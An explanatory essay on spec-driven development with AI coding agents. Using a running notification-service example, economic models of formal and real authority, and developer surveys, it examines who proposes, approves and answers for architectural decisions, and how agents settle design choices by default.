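# Who should choose the design when an AI agent can generate plans and trade-offs

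## What a specification fixes and what it leaves open

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do and which limits it must respect. For most of the history of software, people wrote specifications for other people. A customer or an analyst described the behaviour they wanted, and programmers worked out how to produce it. Since 2025, many developers have been writing specifications for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step work such as writing and changing software. An agent can turn a short specification into a running system, but this involves dozens of choices that the specification does not settle, and either the agent or a person has to make them.

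Some lines of a specification are constraints, which are conditions that a design either meets or breaks. "Customer data stay in the EU" is a constraint because an inspector could check where the servers are. Design decisions are choices about a system's structure or technology that the specification leaves open and that are hard to reverse. Choosing a database is a design decision, but naming a variable is not, since anyone can rename it in a minute. The architect is the person responsible for the design decisions, whatever their job title.

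Researchers define a system's architecture through its design decisions. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus-group report, includes decisions about how to divide a system into components and how to trade one quality against another. *Uncovering Architectural Design Decisions* (2017) uses an older definition from Jansen and colleagues, in which a design decision is a change to the architecture together with its rationale and the rules and new requirements that follow from it. Some decisions have one reason and one consequence, but those that affect many components and become entangled with other decisions are harder to undo.

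The reasons for a decision get lost more easily than the code. Michael Nygard observed in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) that a newcomer who meets an old decision without an explanation can only accept or change it blindly. His remedy was the decision record, a text file of a page or two that sits beside the code and covers a single decision. It has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. In a sample printed in *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026), a team needs data about foods and could build its own database or call an outside service. It picks the service and records that the system will fail whenever the service does. A later reader needs the rejected options to know what the team chose from. Nygard's format has no heading for them, though this sample names one under "context".

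### Specification-first working

A developer can also skip the specification, describe what they want in a chat window and correct the code that comes back, which programmers call vibe coding. The intent is then lost when the chat session ends, so colleagues cannot review it and the next agent cannot read it. Spec-driven development starts from a written document that guides the agent. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, describes it as an inversion in which the specification becomes the source of truth and a tool generates the code from it or verifies the code against it.

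The idea is about fifty years old. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, attributes its return to the fact that AI agents now read the specifications. Agents can read ordinary language, so a specification no longer needs formal notation, and a developer can draft one in minutes with an agent's help. The study found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, 92% of them added in 2026.

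GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* sets out the principle of defining the "what" before the "how". Spec Kit, the toolkit introduced in GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), applies this principle in four phases. First, the developer describes what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a detailed specification of users, their tasks and what success looks like, with no technology in it. Next, the developer supplies the preferred technologies and the constraints (compliance rules, performance targets, old systems to connect to), and the agent writes a technical plan. The agent then breaks the plan into small tasks and finally implements them.

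Amazon's tool Kiro uses three files, for requirements, design and tasks. Kiro's *Feature Specs* prescribes a sentence pattern for requirements: WHEN something happens THE SYSTEM SHALL do something. Requirements written this way are easy to turn into tests, but they fix little of the design. For example, "WHEN an order ships THE SYSTEM SHALL notify the customer" doesn't determine which database to use.

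An agent turns a specification into a system in roughly this order. It reads the specification, searches the existing code and may ask questions. On request, Kiro also checks the requirements for contradictions, ambiguities and gaps. The agent then writes a plan and builds the system. Kiro sorts the tasks by their dependencies and runs independent ones at the same time. Finally, the agent checks its work, which *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) describes as running tests, repairing failures and trying again. Nearly all of the 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed relied on tests that the agents had written.

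The tools differ in where they stop for a person. Agarwal and colleagues compared the documentation of five of them:

| Tool | Where the design goes | When a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSpec | Design file | No approval required |
| Spec Kit | Plan file | The user starts each step |
| Kiro | Design file | Between phases, except in its "Quick Spec" mode |
| Conductor | Plan file | Specification, plan and each phase |
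| MoAI-ADK | Plan file | Specification, before building starts |

Ten of the 21 interviewees approved the specification and then let agents build with little supervision. Seven approved every phase, sometimes after skimming it. GitHub's post suggests asking the agent for several plans and comparing them, but none of the interviewees described tools that present design alternatives.

### The running example

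Take a shop that wants a service to notify customers about their orders. The specification has four limits. A notification must arrive within 60 seconds of a change to the order. Customer data must stay in the EU. Running the service may cost at most €400 a month. And a team of four has to build and run it. Five design questions remain open:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Where does the service run? | A large cloud provider's EU region; a European hosting firm; a large cloud provider's US region |
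| Where does it store its data? | A relational database; a simpler key-value store; a premium database copied across several sites |
| How do orders reach it? | A direct call from the shop's system; a queue that holds messages until the service takes them |
| How many programs is it? | One; a separate program for each channel, such as email and text message |
| Which programming language? | Python; Go; Java |

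A design consists of one answer to each question, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 designs. The EU rule rules out the US region, leaving 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72. The premium database costs more than €400 a month, so the budget excludes it, leaving 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48. Suppose that each of the 48 delivers within 60 seconds and that four people could run any of them. Then all 48 satisfy the specification, and the choice among them must depend on something else.

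*Formal Semantics of Architectural Decision Models* (2018) expresses the same idea mathematically. A design is a partial function that maps open issues to the alternative the architect selected for each. It is partial because the architect may not have reached every issue yet. The meaning of a decision model is the set of all designs that satisfy its constraints. For the notification service, that set contains 48 designs.

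The multiplication assumes that any answer to one question can go with any answer to another, but Nogueira and colleagues note that one decision may enable, constrain or override another. If the European hosting firm did not offer the key-value store, 12 of the 48 designs would drop out, leaving 36. But five questions is very few, and ten more yes-or-no questions would turn the 48 designs into 49,152. *What rationales drive architectural decisions?* (2023) calls it impractical to list all the alternatives for a software design, because there are too many possible architectures. Three answers to a question is a reasonable number. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assembled competing Python libraries for a comparison in *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, they had 170 for 61 kinds of task, close to three for each.

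OpenAI's Symphony specification shows the same thing outside the classroom. OpenAI built Symphony to manage its coding agents by turning a project-management board into a control panel for them. It released the system as a written specification with a sample implementation in Elixir. According to All Things How, the team also had its coding agent build the system from the same text in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python to expose ambiguities. The specification gives no reason to prefer any of the six implementations.

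### Constraints, preferences and unstated expectations

People who write specifications want more than they state as requirements. The EU rule is a hard constraint, so a design that breaks it is rejected, however good it is otherwise. "We would rather work in Python" is a preference. It ranks the 48 designs but removes none, and a large enough saving elsewhere could outweigh it. If the team had written "the service must be in Python", that would be a constraint, and 16 designs would remain.

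An unstated expectation is harder to handle. Nobody in the shop wrote down that a customer should not get the same message twice, because nobody thought they needed to. But many message queues deliver a message again after a fault, so a design with a queue can send duplicates unless the program checks for them. An agent could produce such a design while obeying every written constraint and passing every test derived from the specification. GitHub's post gives the example of a developer who asks for photo sharing in an app and leaves the model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Some of the guesses will be wrong, and the developer often finds out only deep into the build.

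The line about the team of four belongs partly in each group. Read literally, it excludes almost nothing, but its writer probably meant that four people should not have to look after a separate program for every channel. Nobody can tell without asking whether that is a constraint or a preference. This is one reason a draft helps. Some of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study read the agent's version of their own specification and discovered what they had not yet decided.

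A matter can also move from one group to another. A team may decide to ban a technology, and the ban then constrains every later decision. Kiro's "design-first" mode lets developers reverse the usual order by starting with an architecture and deriving feasible requirements from it, so the structure is fixed and the behaviour must fit it.

### The objection from a complete specification

If 48 designs satisfy the specification, one could argue that it is unfinished, because a complete specification would allow only one design and leave no question of who should choose.

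In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a specification precise enough to yield a working program reliably must turn into code or something very like it. The evidence is Symphony's specification, which contains database fields written out as prose, formulas and passages of program code. It is a sixth as long as the Elixir program, yet when Gonzalez asked Anthropic's agent Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs and then made no progress on a trivial test task. That trial, in March 2026, involved one agent and one language, and stronger agents will fail less often. But the argument about precision does not depend on the agent's skill, because a stronger agent must still guess at missing details, even if it guesses better.

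When a specification fixes a design choice, that choice was made while the specification was being written. In Symphony's specification, for example, the system waits ten seconds after a failed run before it tries again, and the wait doubles with each further attempt up to a limit, by default five minutes. A programmer who builds from this text has no decision to make about waiting times, because someone already chose them, or a model did and nobody objected. Similarly, if five lines were added to the notification service's specification, naming the EU region, the relational database, the queue, a single program and Python, only one design would be left. Whoever wrote those lines would have made the five design decisions before the programmer started.

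Most toolmakers in the interviews wanted the "how" kept out of the specification, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specifications in 266 active public projects contain implementation detail. Three-quarters of the specifications with such detail name particular classes, functions, files or library versions, and these references go out of date when someone reorganises the code, even if its behaviour stays the same. Practitioners also reported that their intent kept developing as they built, so early decisions rest on less knowledge than later ones. O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* argues that, for most work with agents, total cost is lowest with a moderately detailed specification, which leaves many design decisions open when the agent starts.

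The objection succeeds when a person has thought through every open question and written down the answers, because the agent then has nothing left to choose. But specifications are seldom written that way. Nearly all of the interviewees had agents draft theirs. Seven read the drafts in full, seven skimmed them or read parts, and five left the review mainly to other agents. If an agent puts a five-minute limit into a long draft and nobody reads that line, the agent has made the decision, even though the limit appears in the developer's specification.

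## Decision rights: who proposes, who chooses and who answers for the result

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a question, as distinct from advising on it or carrying it out. A developer who approves a draft without noticing the agent's five-minute limit has still taken part in that decision, because they had the right to remove the limit and did not use it. They will also have to explain the limit if it causes trouble a year later.

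### Four steps of a decision

Economists met this problem in large companies, where shareholders own the firm but managers run it. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided a decision into four steps. Initiation is generating proposals, ratification is choosing which to carry out, implementation is carrying out the chosen ones, and monitoring is measuring and rewarding the performance of the people involved.

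A person can be responsible for any one of these steps without the others. Consider the choice of where the notification service stores its data. A developer who suggests a key-value store to the agent and leaves the rest to it is only initiating. One who reads the agent's plan and approves it is ratifying. One who only opens the database account, because the agent has no company credit card, is implementing someone else's choice. One who first learns of the database from the monthly bill and checks it against the €400 limit is monitoring.

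People usually use "choosing" to mean ratification, but a person can ratify only what someone has proposed. The option set consists of the designs presented to the person choosing. If the agent submits one of the notification service's 48 designs, the developer can accept or reject that one, but the agent has already eliminated the other 47 before any human looked at them.

Fama and Jensen grouped initiation with implementation, since the same people usually do both, and called the pair decision management. Ratification and monitoring make up decision control. They hypothesised that organisations give management and control to different people when the managers don't bear much of the financial result. A board of directors, for example, ratifies and monitors what the executives propose and carry out. Accountants apply the same principle at lower levels of an organisation, where an employee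 who sends bills should not also record the payments. In a small firm whose owner has the relevant knowledge and bears the losses, one person can take all four steps.

By this reasoning an AI agent should not ratify its own designs, because it bears none of the consequences. The team pays the €400 and gets up at night when the queue jams. The argument fits AI agents imperfectly, since Fama and Jensen were writing about managers who serve themselves at the owners' expense, and a coding agent has no salary or career to protect. But the agent can still favour designs that the team would not have chosen, and the team bears the consequences whatever the cause.

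In their account, an organisation also saves money by leaving initiation and implementation to whoever has detailed knowledge that is costly to pass on. In software, both the agent and the team have such knowledge. An agent can read a whole codebase in minutes, but only the team may know that its one database specialist is leaving in March.

The rule about bills has a close parallel in work with agents. When the same agent writes a program and its tests, as was common among Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees, the agent that carried out the decision also supplies the evidence of how well it went. A developer who approves the program because the tests pass still ratifies it, but has left much of the monitoring to the agent.

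### Formal and real authority

The right to approve a proposal gives little control to someone who can't judge it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board they barely influence, and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

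Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate. They face several projects that look alike at the outset, some of which would turn out badly. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the principal knows, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. If neither knows, they do nothing.

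Now put the architect in the principal's place and the AI agent in the subordinate's. Suppose that the architect is informed about a question 20% of the time and the agent 95% of the time:

| Who is informed | Share of questions | Who settles them |
|---|---|---|
| The architect, with or without the agent | 20% | The architect |
| Only the agent | 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% | The agent |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% | Nobody, for now |

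The architect has formal authority over every question but real authority over only a fifth of them. The two starting percentages are hypothetical, but the same gap appears whenever the agent is usually informed and the architect usually isn't.

An architect who accepts these proposals need not be lazy. In the model, the principal's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value of the project she would pick herself, *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to become informed, and *α* is the share of *B* she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. If their interests match perfectly, *α* is 1.

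Let *B* be 100 points and *α* be 0.9. Leaving out the effort of learning, the architect can expect 20 + 0.76 × 90 = 88.4 points. Studying enough to be informed half the time would raise this to 92.75, a gain of 4.35 points for understanding two and a half times as many questions. With *α* at 0.5, the same studying would raise the payoff from 58 to 73.75, which is much more likely to justify the effort. Each extra percentage point of *E* adds 1 − *eα* points, a gain that shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or closer to the architect's wishes. By the model's standards, it is therefore sensible for an architect to read less as agents improve, but the architect loses real authority with each improvement.

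The same arithmetic gives the value of the formal right to decide. If the architect gave that right to the agent, the agent would settle every question it understood and take the architect's advice only on the rest. The architect's payoff would fall from 88.4 to 86.5 points with *α* at 0.9, and from 58 to 48.5 with *α* at 0.5. The loss comes entirely from the 19% of questions (0.2 × 0.95) on which both are informed and the architect could have overruled the agent. The right to decide is therefore worth most to people who know enough to disagree with the agent and have reason to do so.

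Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority to the subordinate even though the principal keeps the formal right. One is overload, because a superior who oversees many activities has little time to learn about each. Urgency also shifts authority, as does a rule that several superiors must agree before they can intervene. Late involvement does too, and outside examiners who wait for the finished thesis usually have to accept it. An architect who supervises six agents at once, and starts thinking about the database only when the complete plan arrives, is in a similar position.

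The model fits AI agents less well in two respects. Its main argument for giving away formal authority is that subordinates investigate more thoroughly when nobody can overrule them. That argument concerns human motivation, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same of a coding agent. The model also treats knowledge as all or nothing, whereas an architect may know relational databases well and key-value stores hardly at all. Such an architect can still learn from the proposal itself. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify at once, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. A load test that the architect can rerun is hard information, while an agent's statement that a queue will be easier to maintain is soft.

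### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have more often placed these arrangements on a scale. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from research on underwater robots by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It runs from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Half a century later, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The scales line up roughly as follows, with the older one in the condensed form in which people usually cite it:

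| Ten levels of 1978 | Nearest user role of 2025 | Who settles a design question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The human does the whole job | None | The human |
| 2–4. The computer lists options, recommends one, or picks one that the human may ignore | Operator or collaborator | The human |
| 5. The computer acts if the human approves | Approver | The human formally, often the computer in effect |
| 6. The computer acts unless the human stops it in time | Between approver and observer | The computer, subject to a veto |
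| 7–10. The computer acts, and informs the human always, on request, or only if it sees fit | Observer | The computer |

Sheridan and Verplank used four of their ten levels to distinguish what the human learns afterwards. Feng and colleagues covered all four with one role, the observer, who can read a log and press an emergency off-switch. They drew finer distinctions at the planning stage. An operator plans and asks the agent for help with parts of the work. A collaborator shares the planning, edits the agent's draft and can take over any task. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and asks for preferences along the way. The consultant can request changes but may have no way to take over. An approver sees the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for comments on it and comes back only when it gets stuck or needs approval for something consequential.

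The condensed scale of 1978 has no counterpart to the consultant, and the difference between consultant and approver matters for design decisions. In Feng and colleagues' running example, an agent has to write a report. At the consultant level, it asks what the user needs from the report. At the approver level, it has already chosen a format and asks for confirmation. With the notification service, the agent would ask a consultant "How will you want to search old messages?" and an approver "I'll use the key-value store, all right?" Both would end up approving a database, but only the consultant's preferences would have influenced which one.

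Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as something its developers can set deliberately, separately from its capability. A very capable agent can still stop and ask before each step. They propose to measure how much human involvement an agent needs by running it on tasks without help, then adding more involvement each round until its success rate passes a threshold. This works when success is measurable. But all 48 designs for the notification service would pass, so the test could not show whether the human should have had a say in choosing among them.

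They also concede that the difference between neighbouring levels can be small. An agent that needs only a click of approval to do something dangerous is, in practice, about as risky as one that needs no click. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the person who clicks has formal authority.

A single level for a whole session is also too coarse. An agent might offer the developer a choice of three databases, which is level 2 on the older scale, and in the same plan set the retry times without mentioning them, which is close to level 10. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), the engineer K. Eric Drexler divides the work into separate roles instead. Some AI systems generate competing plans, different systems evaluate them, people choose, and other systems with narrow tasks carry out the chosen plan. This adds an evaluation step between initiation and ratification in Fama and Jensen's four steps, so the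 system that wrote a plan is not the only one to assess it.

Drexler's arrangement can make it easier to inform the principal, but she still has to understand the evaluations, so the problem of the uninformed principal remains. A participant in the focus group behind *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* already does a rough version by hand, passing requirements between different models and letting them criticise each other. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes, and two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things.

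### Where developers draw the line

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent and what "collaboration" means* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a survey of developers from August and September 2026. The researchers kept 242 respondents, of whom 171 used coding agents at least monthly. Respondents placed 19 tasks on a five-point scale from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". The table shows the 171 users' answers for six of these tasks, sorted by the decision step each is closest to. "Human" includes "mainly the human", and "agent" includes "mainly the agent".

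| Step | Task | Human | About equally | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Developing and criticising ideas in a specification or plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Initiation | Throwaway prototypes of alternative approaches | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| Ratification | Final judgement that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Implementation | Writing code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
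| Monitoring | Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Monitoring | Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |

Agent users want people to make the final judgement and agents to do most of the building. For monitoring, they want people to set the standard of evidence but are evenly divided over who should check changes against it. Respondents who don't use agents would give people a larger role. Among them, 96% would keep the final judgement for people, and only 38% would leave prototypes to an agent.

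None of the 19 tasks involves choosing a design. The closest is judging that a change is ready to ship, but by then the team may have built on the database for weeks, and a reviewer who dislikes it has to consider the work of starting again. So readers can't tell from the 86% who picked the database. Earlier in the process, comparing working prototypes is a good way to choose between two designs, but if the agent also decides which alternatives to build, it has shaped the set of options.

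Ververs and colleagues compared these answers with practice in 2025, which they reconstructed from the writings and one recorded coding session of four well-known early adopters: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. All four made the decisions about architecture and technology themselves. Their agents could draft specifications and suggest alternatives but had no authority to decide. In the 2026 answers, humans and agents shared two tasks that these four had treated as human work: judging which information matters for a task and splitting the work into pieces that a human can review. Ververs and colleagues attribute the changes to agents becoming better at planning and at managing their own context.

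Both tasks happen before approval. An agent that selects the information may leave out the decision record that explains why the team abandoned key-value stores. An agent that splits the work can put a design choice in one piece and its consequences in another, so no reviewer sees them together.

"Shared" describes the average, though. On judging information, 46% of users favoured the human, 28% favoured the agent, and 26% chose "about equally", so much of that average comes from people who disagree with each other. The comparison over time is also weak, because it is between four expert bloggers and 171 volunteers. It shows that a purely human division is no longer typical among these respondents, but not how quickly ordinary developers changed their habits.

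Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 people how much autonomy they gave their coding agents. The final survey used a plain scale from close supervision to independent work, because pilot participants found the five user roles of Feng and colleagues hard and slow to interpret. Across 11 activities, respondents gave high autonomy most often in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often in planning (34%) and in security and compliance (39%).

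In a statistical model by Wu and colleagues, developers' overall tendency to give agents more or less autonomy accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while consistent differences between activities accounted for 2.1%. Who is running an agent is therefore a better guide to its autonomy than whether it is planning or testing. Even in planning, 13% of respondents let the agent work independently. The remaining 70.3% of the variation includes measurement error and each person's own pattern across activities, so the type of activity may matter a good deal to individuals who disagree about which activities are safe to hand over.

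In the shop's team of four, one developer might choose every database personally while another lets the agent choose, without the team ever discussing it. Habit may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, which makes it awkward to be strict about design and relaxed about documentation. The written answers that Ververs and colleagues collected are consistent with this, since some respondents described personal preferences about working with agents without giving an engineering reason.

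Developers also correct designs after handing the work to an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 54% said they intervene when the agent chooses a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 65% when it misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction. Only 34% named risky or destructive commands as a reason.

Developers pay less attention to requests for permission. Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of action that an agent may request permission for, such as running a command, reading a file or changing a configuration. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy in planning and architecture also approved each of the seven kinds without close review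 more often, so they did not compensate for that autonomy by checking requests more closely.

Developers can reasonably approve a familiar, harmless command without looking closely, and the survey did not ask which actions respondents had allowed in advance. But some requests contain design decisions. One of the seven kinds covers changes to deployment, infrastructure and database configuration. A developer who quickly approves a request to set up a managed database has also approved the choice of database, even though the on-screen question was about permission to run a command.

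*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) offers a check on self-reports, because Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers at work for 45 minutes each, as well as surveying another 99. Eleven of the 13 were building something new, and all 11 controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. In the survey, 50 of the 99 mentioned driving the requirements and architecture, although no question asked about this. Three of the observed developers were working on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead the implementation, without necessarily reading its code. Two of these three still exercised some right of approval by refusing software libraries that the agent proposed to install.

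These sessions took place between August and October 2025. The participants chose their own tasks and knew that researchers were watching, which both encourage careful work. Interviews by Agarwal and colleagues suggest that agents have probably taken on more of the drafting since then, so more people may now start by editing a draft instead of writing the plan themselves. The interviewees and the session participants differ too much for a comparison to measure the change.

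The samples limit how far these numbers generalize. Ververs and colleagues advertised through personal contacts and 21 LinkedIn groups, so their response rate is unknown, and 63% of those who gave a country worked in Germany. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, and they excluded people who had given up on agents. Huang and colleagues wrote to people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and 6% replied. The percentages therefore describe volunteers with an interest in the subject. Comparisons within a sample, such as between planning and testing, are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

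Self-reports are also weak evidence of who actually decides. Ververs and colleagues asked who *should* do each task, but a developer can sincerely believe that humans should make the final judgement and still approve forty files with little review. Wu and colleagues asked about actual habits, but relied on respondents' memory of the past month. None of the surveys measured how much respondents knew about the proposals they approved, which is the *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model. Answers like the 86% describe formal authority, and developers could give them even if an agent settled three-quarters of the design questions. To estimate real authority, a researcher would need records of what the agent proposed, what the human understood, and what changed as a result.

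### Teams without an architect

It may also be unclear which human holds the right to decide. In *Hidden or Formal Architects*, Borowa, Nowak and Nowak (2026) surveyed practitioners from 54 companies and interviewed seven of them. In 38 of the 54 teams, nobody had a formal architect role. Senior developers, specialists and technical leads had most of the influence over decisions, which usually followed a group discussion. Although 16 respondents said their team had an architect, 21 said that one frequently or always took part in decisions. Borowa and colleagues infer that some teams informally treat someone as the architect because that person knows the project best.

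People already separated formal from real authority before AI agents were involved. Respondents with more than ten years of experience reported having the final say more often than they reported taking part in the decisions. One explanation from the interviews was that senior people are busy and leave the decisions to others, which is the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe. Juniors were less involved, and 26% of them never took part. One interviewee thought that young developers are too nervous to propose designs.

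An agent could upset such arrangements, because they depend on who speaks up. In a team of four with no architect, the newest member can ask an agent for a complete plan and present it the same afternoon. If the most experienced colleague isn't involved, the newest member approves the plan by default. This is conjecture, because Borowa and colleagues did not study AI agents. An agent could also help, since a nervous junior with a worked-out plan may contribute more. Most respondents in teams of up to five thought a formal architect unnecessary, whereas all those in teams of more than twenty wanted one. The small teams may still need to agree on who can approve an agent's design.

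The study recruited at two career fairs in Warsaw and through social media, and most respondents came from Poland and other European countries. Its figure of 38 teams out of 54 is therefore weak evidence about software firms in general. Such figures depend heavily on whom researchers ask. In an earlier survey that recruited from online communities for software architecture, only 5 of 101 participants had no architect on their projects.

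### Answering for the result

An agent can make proposals and even choices, but almost everyone who has discussed the matter thinks people should remain accountable. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, users and non-users of agents overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. The four early adopters took the same view in 2025. Ververs and colleagues describe this position with a scheme from project management that separates responsibility for doing a task from accountability for it. On this view, an agent can be responsible for a task but never accountable for it.

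*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* reports on a focus group that reached the same conclusion and added architectural decisions to the list. The group broadly agreed that three things stay human: making architectural decisions, being accountable for them, and writing the rules that both people and agents must follow. One participant's company has a rules document that no AI may change. The 90-minute moderated discussion took place in July 2026 at EuroPLoP, a software patterns conference in Irsee, Germany, and 19 of the 22 participants contributed actively. Of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, twelve worked in universities and six in industry, and their median experience in architecture was five years.

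A plenary discussion can produce agreement because dissenters stay quiet, and people who attend a design conference have reason to value human designers. The participants' own stories were less clear-cut than the consensus. One participant was pleased that Claude, Anthropic's model, had confirmed that a component should become a separate service and then carried out the split after a short exchange. The group also worried about routine approval and about "cognitive debt", the gradual loss of understanding when people accept decisions without thinking them through. It wanted more human control over more critical decisions.

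Accountability becomes harder to defend as real authority shrinks. The architect in the earlier calculation answers for 100% of the questions but effectively settled only 20% of them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of developers worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. A focus group participant who spoke as a lawyer insisted on one human who can be punished, but others doubted that anyone would accept a single person answering for a huge system that agents maintain. They thought that either the company that supplies the AI would have to pay for the damage, or the firm that uses it would have to employ enough people to oversee it properly.

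Both proposals fit Fama and Jensen's argument that control belongs with those who bear the results, or with someone acting on their behalf. A supplier that had to pay for failures would want a say in which designs its agents may build, while a firm that keeps the liability would have to pay for the time its architects need to become informed.

The focus group also pointed out that the people who build an agent's "harness" make design decisions, though the usual picture includes only one developer and one agent. Participants used the word for everything around the model that instructs and checks it, such as company standards, background documents and automatic tests. Non-programmers who build applications by describing them to an agent never consider the architecture, but as one participant put it, "whoever did the harness, did the architecture." If a platform team writes into the harness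 that every new service must use the relational database, it has chosen the notification service's database before the four developers write their specification, even though those developers will get the call when the database fails.

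## Design choices the agent makes by default

A platform team that writes a relational database into its harness knows that it has chosen one, but agents also settle design questions that nobody on the team has thought about. An agent makes an implicit decision when it settles such a question without presenting it as a choice. Suppose a developer types "build the notification service from this specification", and the agent creates tables in a relational database. The agent has decided where the service stores its data, and the developer may never learn that there was a choice.

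A delegated decision differs from an implicit one because the person knows about the question and hands it over, as in "Use whichever database four people can run most easily." The agent may choose the same database in both cases, but the developer who delegated has set a criterion, expects an answer and can ask for the reasons. A developer who doesn't know there was a choice has no occasion to do any of this. In Fama and Jensen's terms, delegation transfers ratification to the agent, while an implicit decision goes from initiation to implementation without anyone ratifying it.

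Whether a decision is implicit depends partly on what the developer knows. A developer who has run message queues knows that every queue needs a rule for messages that repeatedly fail, and may deliberately leave that rule to the agent. A newcomer could type the same prompt and get the same code without knowing that the rule exists. A useful test is whether the developer could have identified the decision before the agent made it.

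### Five mechanisms

*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes five ways coding agents make architectural decisions, based on a survey of six tools in early 2026.

**Model selection** affects the design before the agent reads the specification. Different models structure code differently for the same request, so a developer who switches models, perhaps to save money, also changes the design.

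**Task decomposition** is how an agent divides a large job. Claude Code can give individual files to separate sub-agents, and the coding tool Cursor can run several agents in parallel on separate copies of a project. Each agent needs a piece it can finish alone, so the program tends to be split the same way as the work. If one sub-agent handles email and another handles text messages, the notification service may end up as two programs, even though its specification left open whether to split it.

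**Default configuration** covers the settings a developer could have specified but didn't. Many tools read an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session, and some can run automatic checks on the agent's work. Developers have to set these up themselves, and without them the agent falls back on the patterns in its training data.

**Scaffolding** means generating the skeleton of a project, often from a template. Whoever wrote the template has already chosen the framework, database, login system and hosting. Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, which build web applications from a description, all start with React, TypeScript and Tailwind. Agents that generate a whole project from one prompt make all of these choices in a single reply, usually without giving reasons.

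**Integration protocols** determine how the finished system connects to other services, and the toolmaker chooses the method. Tools built on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, produce systems that use the same standard. Older tools write each connection directly into the program, which ties the program to the platform that generated it.

When a default comes from a template or a protocol, someone at a company chose it and could in principle explain why, but no one made that choice for a default that comes from training data. Konrad and colleagues derived their list of mechanisms from how the tools work, so we can't tell from it how many design decisions each mechanism accounts for.

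### One chatbot, three prompts

To illustrate the effect of prompts, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, with default settings and no shared context:

| What the prompt requested | Lines of code | Files | Main components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of frequently asked questions | 141 | 2 | Question loader, chat handler |
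| Return structured data and check it against a schema | 472 | 4 | Schema, retry handler, fallback |
| Act as an agent that can search a knowledge base, look up an account and hand over to a human | 827 | 6 | Tool registry, agent loop, SQLite database |

A chatbot that can look up a customer's account does more than one that answers from a fixed list, and a human programmer would also need more code to build it. Much of the growth from 141 to 827 lines therefore reflects the functionality requested, although the paper describes the prompts as the same task in three wordings. The paper acknowledges that the prompts contained architectural expectations and that each ran only once, with one tool, and it offers the result as an illustration, not proof.

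The components are more informative than the line counts. As summarised, the third prompt doesn't mention a database, yet the program included one to store its state. The second prompt asked only for a schema check, but the program also had a retry handler and a fallback. These implicit decisions were quite sensible, since the chatbot has to do something when a reply doesn't fit the schema. Konrad and colleagues expect some of these extra components to disappear as models improve, because a model that always returned valid data would need no retries. Others will stay, because a program that lets a model call tools will always need something to route the calls.

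*Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (October 2026) follows up with eleven structural measurements under four sets of instructions. The size of the instructions' effect depended on the architecture, so wording that reorganises one codebase may not change another.

### What agents pick when nobody specifies

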